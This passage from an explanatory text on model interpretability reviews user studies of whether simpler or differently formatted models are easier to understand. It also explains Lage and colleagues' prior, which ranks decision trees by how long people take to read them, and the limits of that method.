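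Earlier studies that Fürnkranz and colleagues review suggest that familiarity with a subject affects whether people prefer simpler models. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models. The students found larger models easier to understand for employment data, which they were expected to know something about, and smaller models easier for data about contact lenses, which they were not expected to know about. In 1993, Kononenko reported that medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short.

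In the alien experiments, Lage and colleagues found that participants rated rule sets as harder to use when they were longer or contained more new concepts. But participants on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour if they finish quickly, so their ratings may partly reflect this incentive.

Two studies from 2026 compare models or solutions of the same size. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) started with two formulas, one that predicts loan defaults from seven inputs and one that detects fraud from four. They rewrote each formula as a sentence saying which inputs should be high or low, as a scorecard with points, and as a count of conditions met. Each original and its three rewrites used the same inputs, so they would count as equally interpretable if judged by number of inputs.

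The 36 respondents answered 92–100% of the comprehension questions correctly for every form, but found all three rewritten versions easier than the formula. The version they chose for practical use depended on their profession. The 14 people who worked in finance or risk chose the sentence in 57% of cases and the scorecard or count in 29%. For the 20 AI researchers, the figures were 18% and 72%.

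Lumadjeng and colleagues did not tell respondents how accurate each form was. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision–recall curve, where a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing on the loan data scores about 0.10. The loan formula scored 0.885, the sentence 0.642, the scorecard 0.329 and the count 0.300, so the AI researchers mostly chose the forms that had lost the most accuracy. A purpose-built scorecard might do much better, because these used each input's median as the cut-off instead of searching for the best one.

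Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Interpretability*, studied solutions to a packing problem instead of predictive models. They showed 73 people pairs of equally good ways to pack items into bins and asked which was easier to understand. People preferred solutions that were neatly ordered, had simple contents in each bin, and resembled what a simple packing strategy would produce. They decided faster when the two solutions differed more in how closely they followed that strategy, but differences in order or in the simplicity of the contents had no reliable link with speed.

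People's opinions of a model may not predict how they use it either. In the first apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people reported more confidence in the two-input model with visible coefficients than in the opaque eight-input model. Yet their estimates followed the two models equally closely, in that experiment and the next two. People would have been more accurate on ordinary apartments if they had copied either model's predictions.

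### Replacing size with measured response times

If no single measure of size works everywhere, a modeller can measure people's responses directly. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, built a prior from the time people take to work out a model's output. For each case, a model's score is

T − (average response time)

where T is a cap on response times, and the score is 0 if the average exceeds the cap. The prior probability of a model is proportional to its average score over a sample of cases. With a cap of 60 seconds, a tree that takes 20 seconds scores 40 and one that takes 40 seconds scores 20, so the first is twice as probable. With a cap of 120 seconds, it is only 1.25 times as probable. The order of the trees stays the same, but the strength of the preference depends on the cap.

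Timing people on hundreds of trees would cost too much, so the method tests only a few:

1. **Find accurate models.** An algorithm trained 500 varied decision trees for each data set and rejected those below an accuracy threshold.
2. **Time the users.** Each user saw one tree and answered eight questions about what it would predict.
3. **Estimate the other times.** A Gaussian process predicted response times for the untested trees, with a margin of uncertainty. It assumed that trees that rely on similar inputs take similar times.
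4. **Choose the next tree.** The algorithm subtracted the uncertainty from each predicted time and picked the tree with the lowest result. It then returned to step 2, for ten rounds in all.

Suppose three untested trees have predicted times of 20, 22 and 25 seconds, with uncertainties of 2, 6 and 1. Subtracting each uncertainty from its predicted time gives 18, 16 and 24, so users see the second tree next. It has the best chance of being much faster than predicted, even though the first tree has a lower predicted time.

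Before involving people, Lage and colleagues compared four measures of size: the number of nodes in a tree, the average path length, the number of inputs in the whole tree and the average number of inputs on a path. The best model by one measure could rank far lower by another. They also simulated the search by assuming that users cared about one of these measures. Over ten rounds, the search found better models than testing ten at random.

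They then ran the search with machine-learning students and postdoctoral researchers. Nine people read trees that separated edible from poisonous mushrooms, and seven read trees that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Response times fell over the rounds on both data sets. The search settled on a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data and one with the fewest inputs for the census data, though it had no access to any of these measures.

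This suggests that the right measure of size depends on the data, but the evidence is weak. Each data set had only one run, and with so few people the differences in response time were not statistically significant. Practice probably explains little of the improvement, since one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster.

A pilot on Mechanical Turk showed that larger groups are difficult to use. People took an average of 31.6 seconds for a tree with medium-length paths and 30.9 seconds for one with long paths, but their times varied too much for the comparison to be useful. A full search with groups of that size would have cost about $1,000.

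The method also optimises only one of the four outcomes. The apartment experiments suggest that a model people can easily predict may not help them catch its mistakes. Lage and colleagues note that another task, such as finding errors, could replace the timed questions.

Afrabandpey and colleagues' objection to interpretability priors applies here too, since how quickly a student reads a tree is no evidence about which mushrooms are poisonous. But the formula gives every tree above the accuracy threshold the same likelihood, so response times affect only the choice among trees that the modeller has already accepted as accurate enough. The likelihood depends on the share of cases a tree gets right, not the number of records, so the preference for trees that people read quickly does not fade as data accumulate, as the influence of an ordinary soft prior would.

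That reply works because the prior is used like a utility function. Choosing the most probable tree is the same as choosing the fastest one to read among those that pass the threshold. The objection would apply again if someone used these probabilities as beliefs, for example to average the forecasts of several trees.

Setting the threshold means deciding how much accuracy to give up. On the census data it was 80%, while the best trees reached 83%. On the mushroom data it was 95%, although some trees made no mistakes on the validation data. A tree that misclassified one mushroom in twenty could therefore be chosen because it was quicker to read, even if it classified some poisonous mushrooms as edible.
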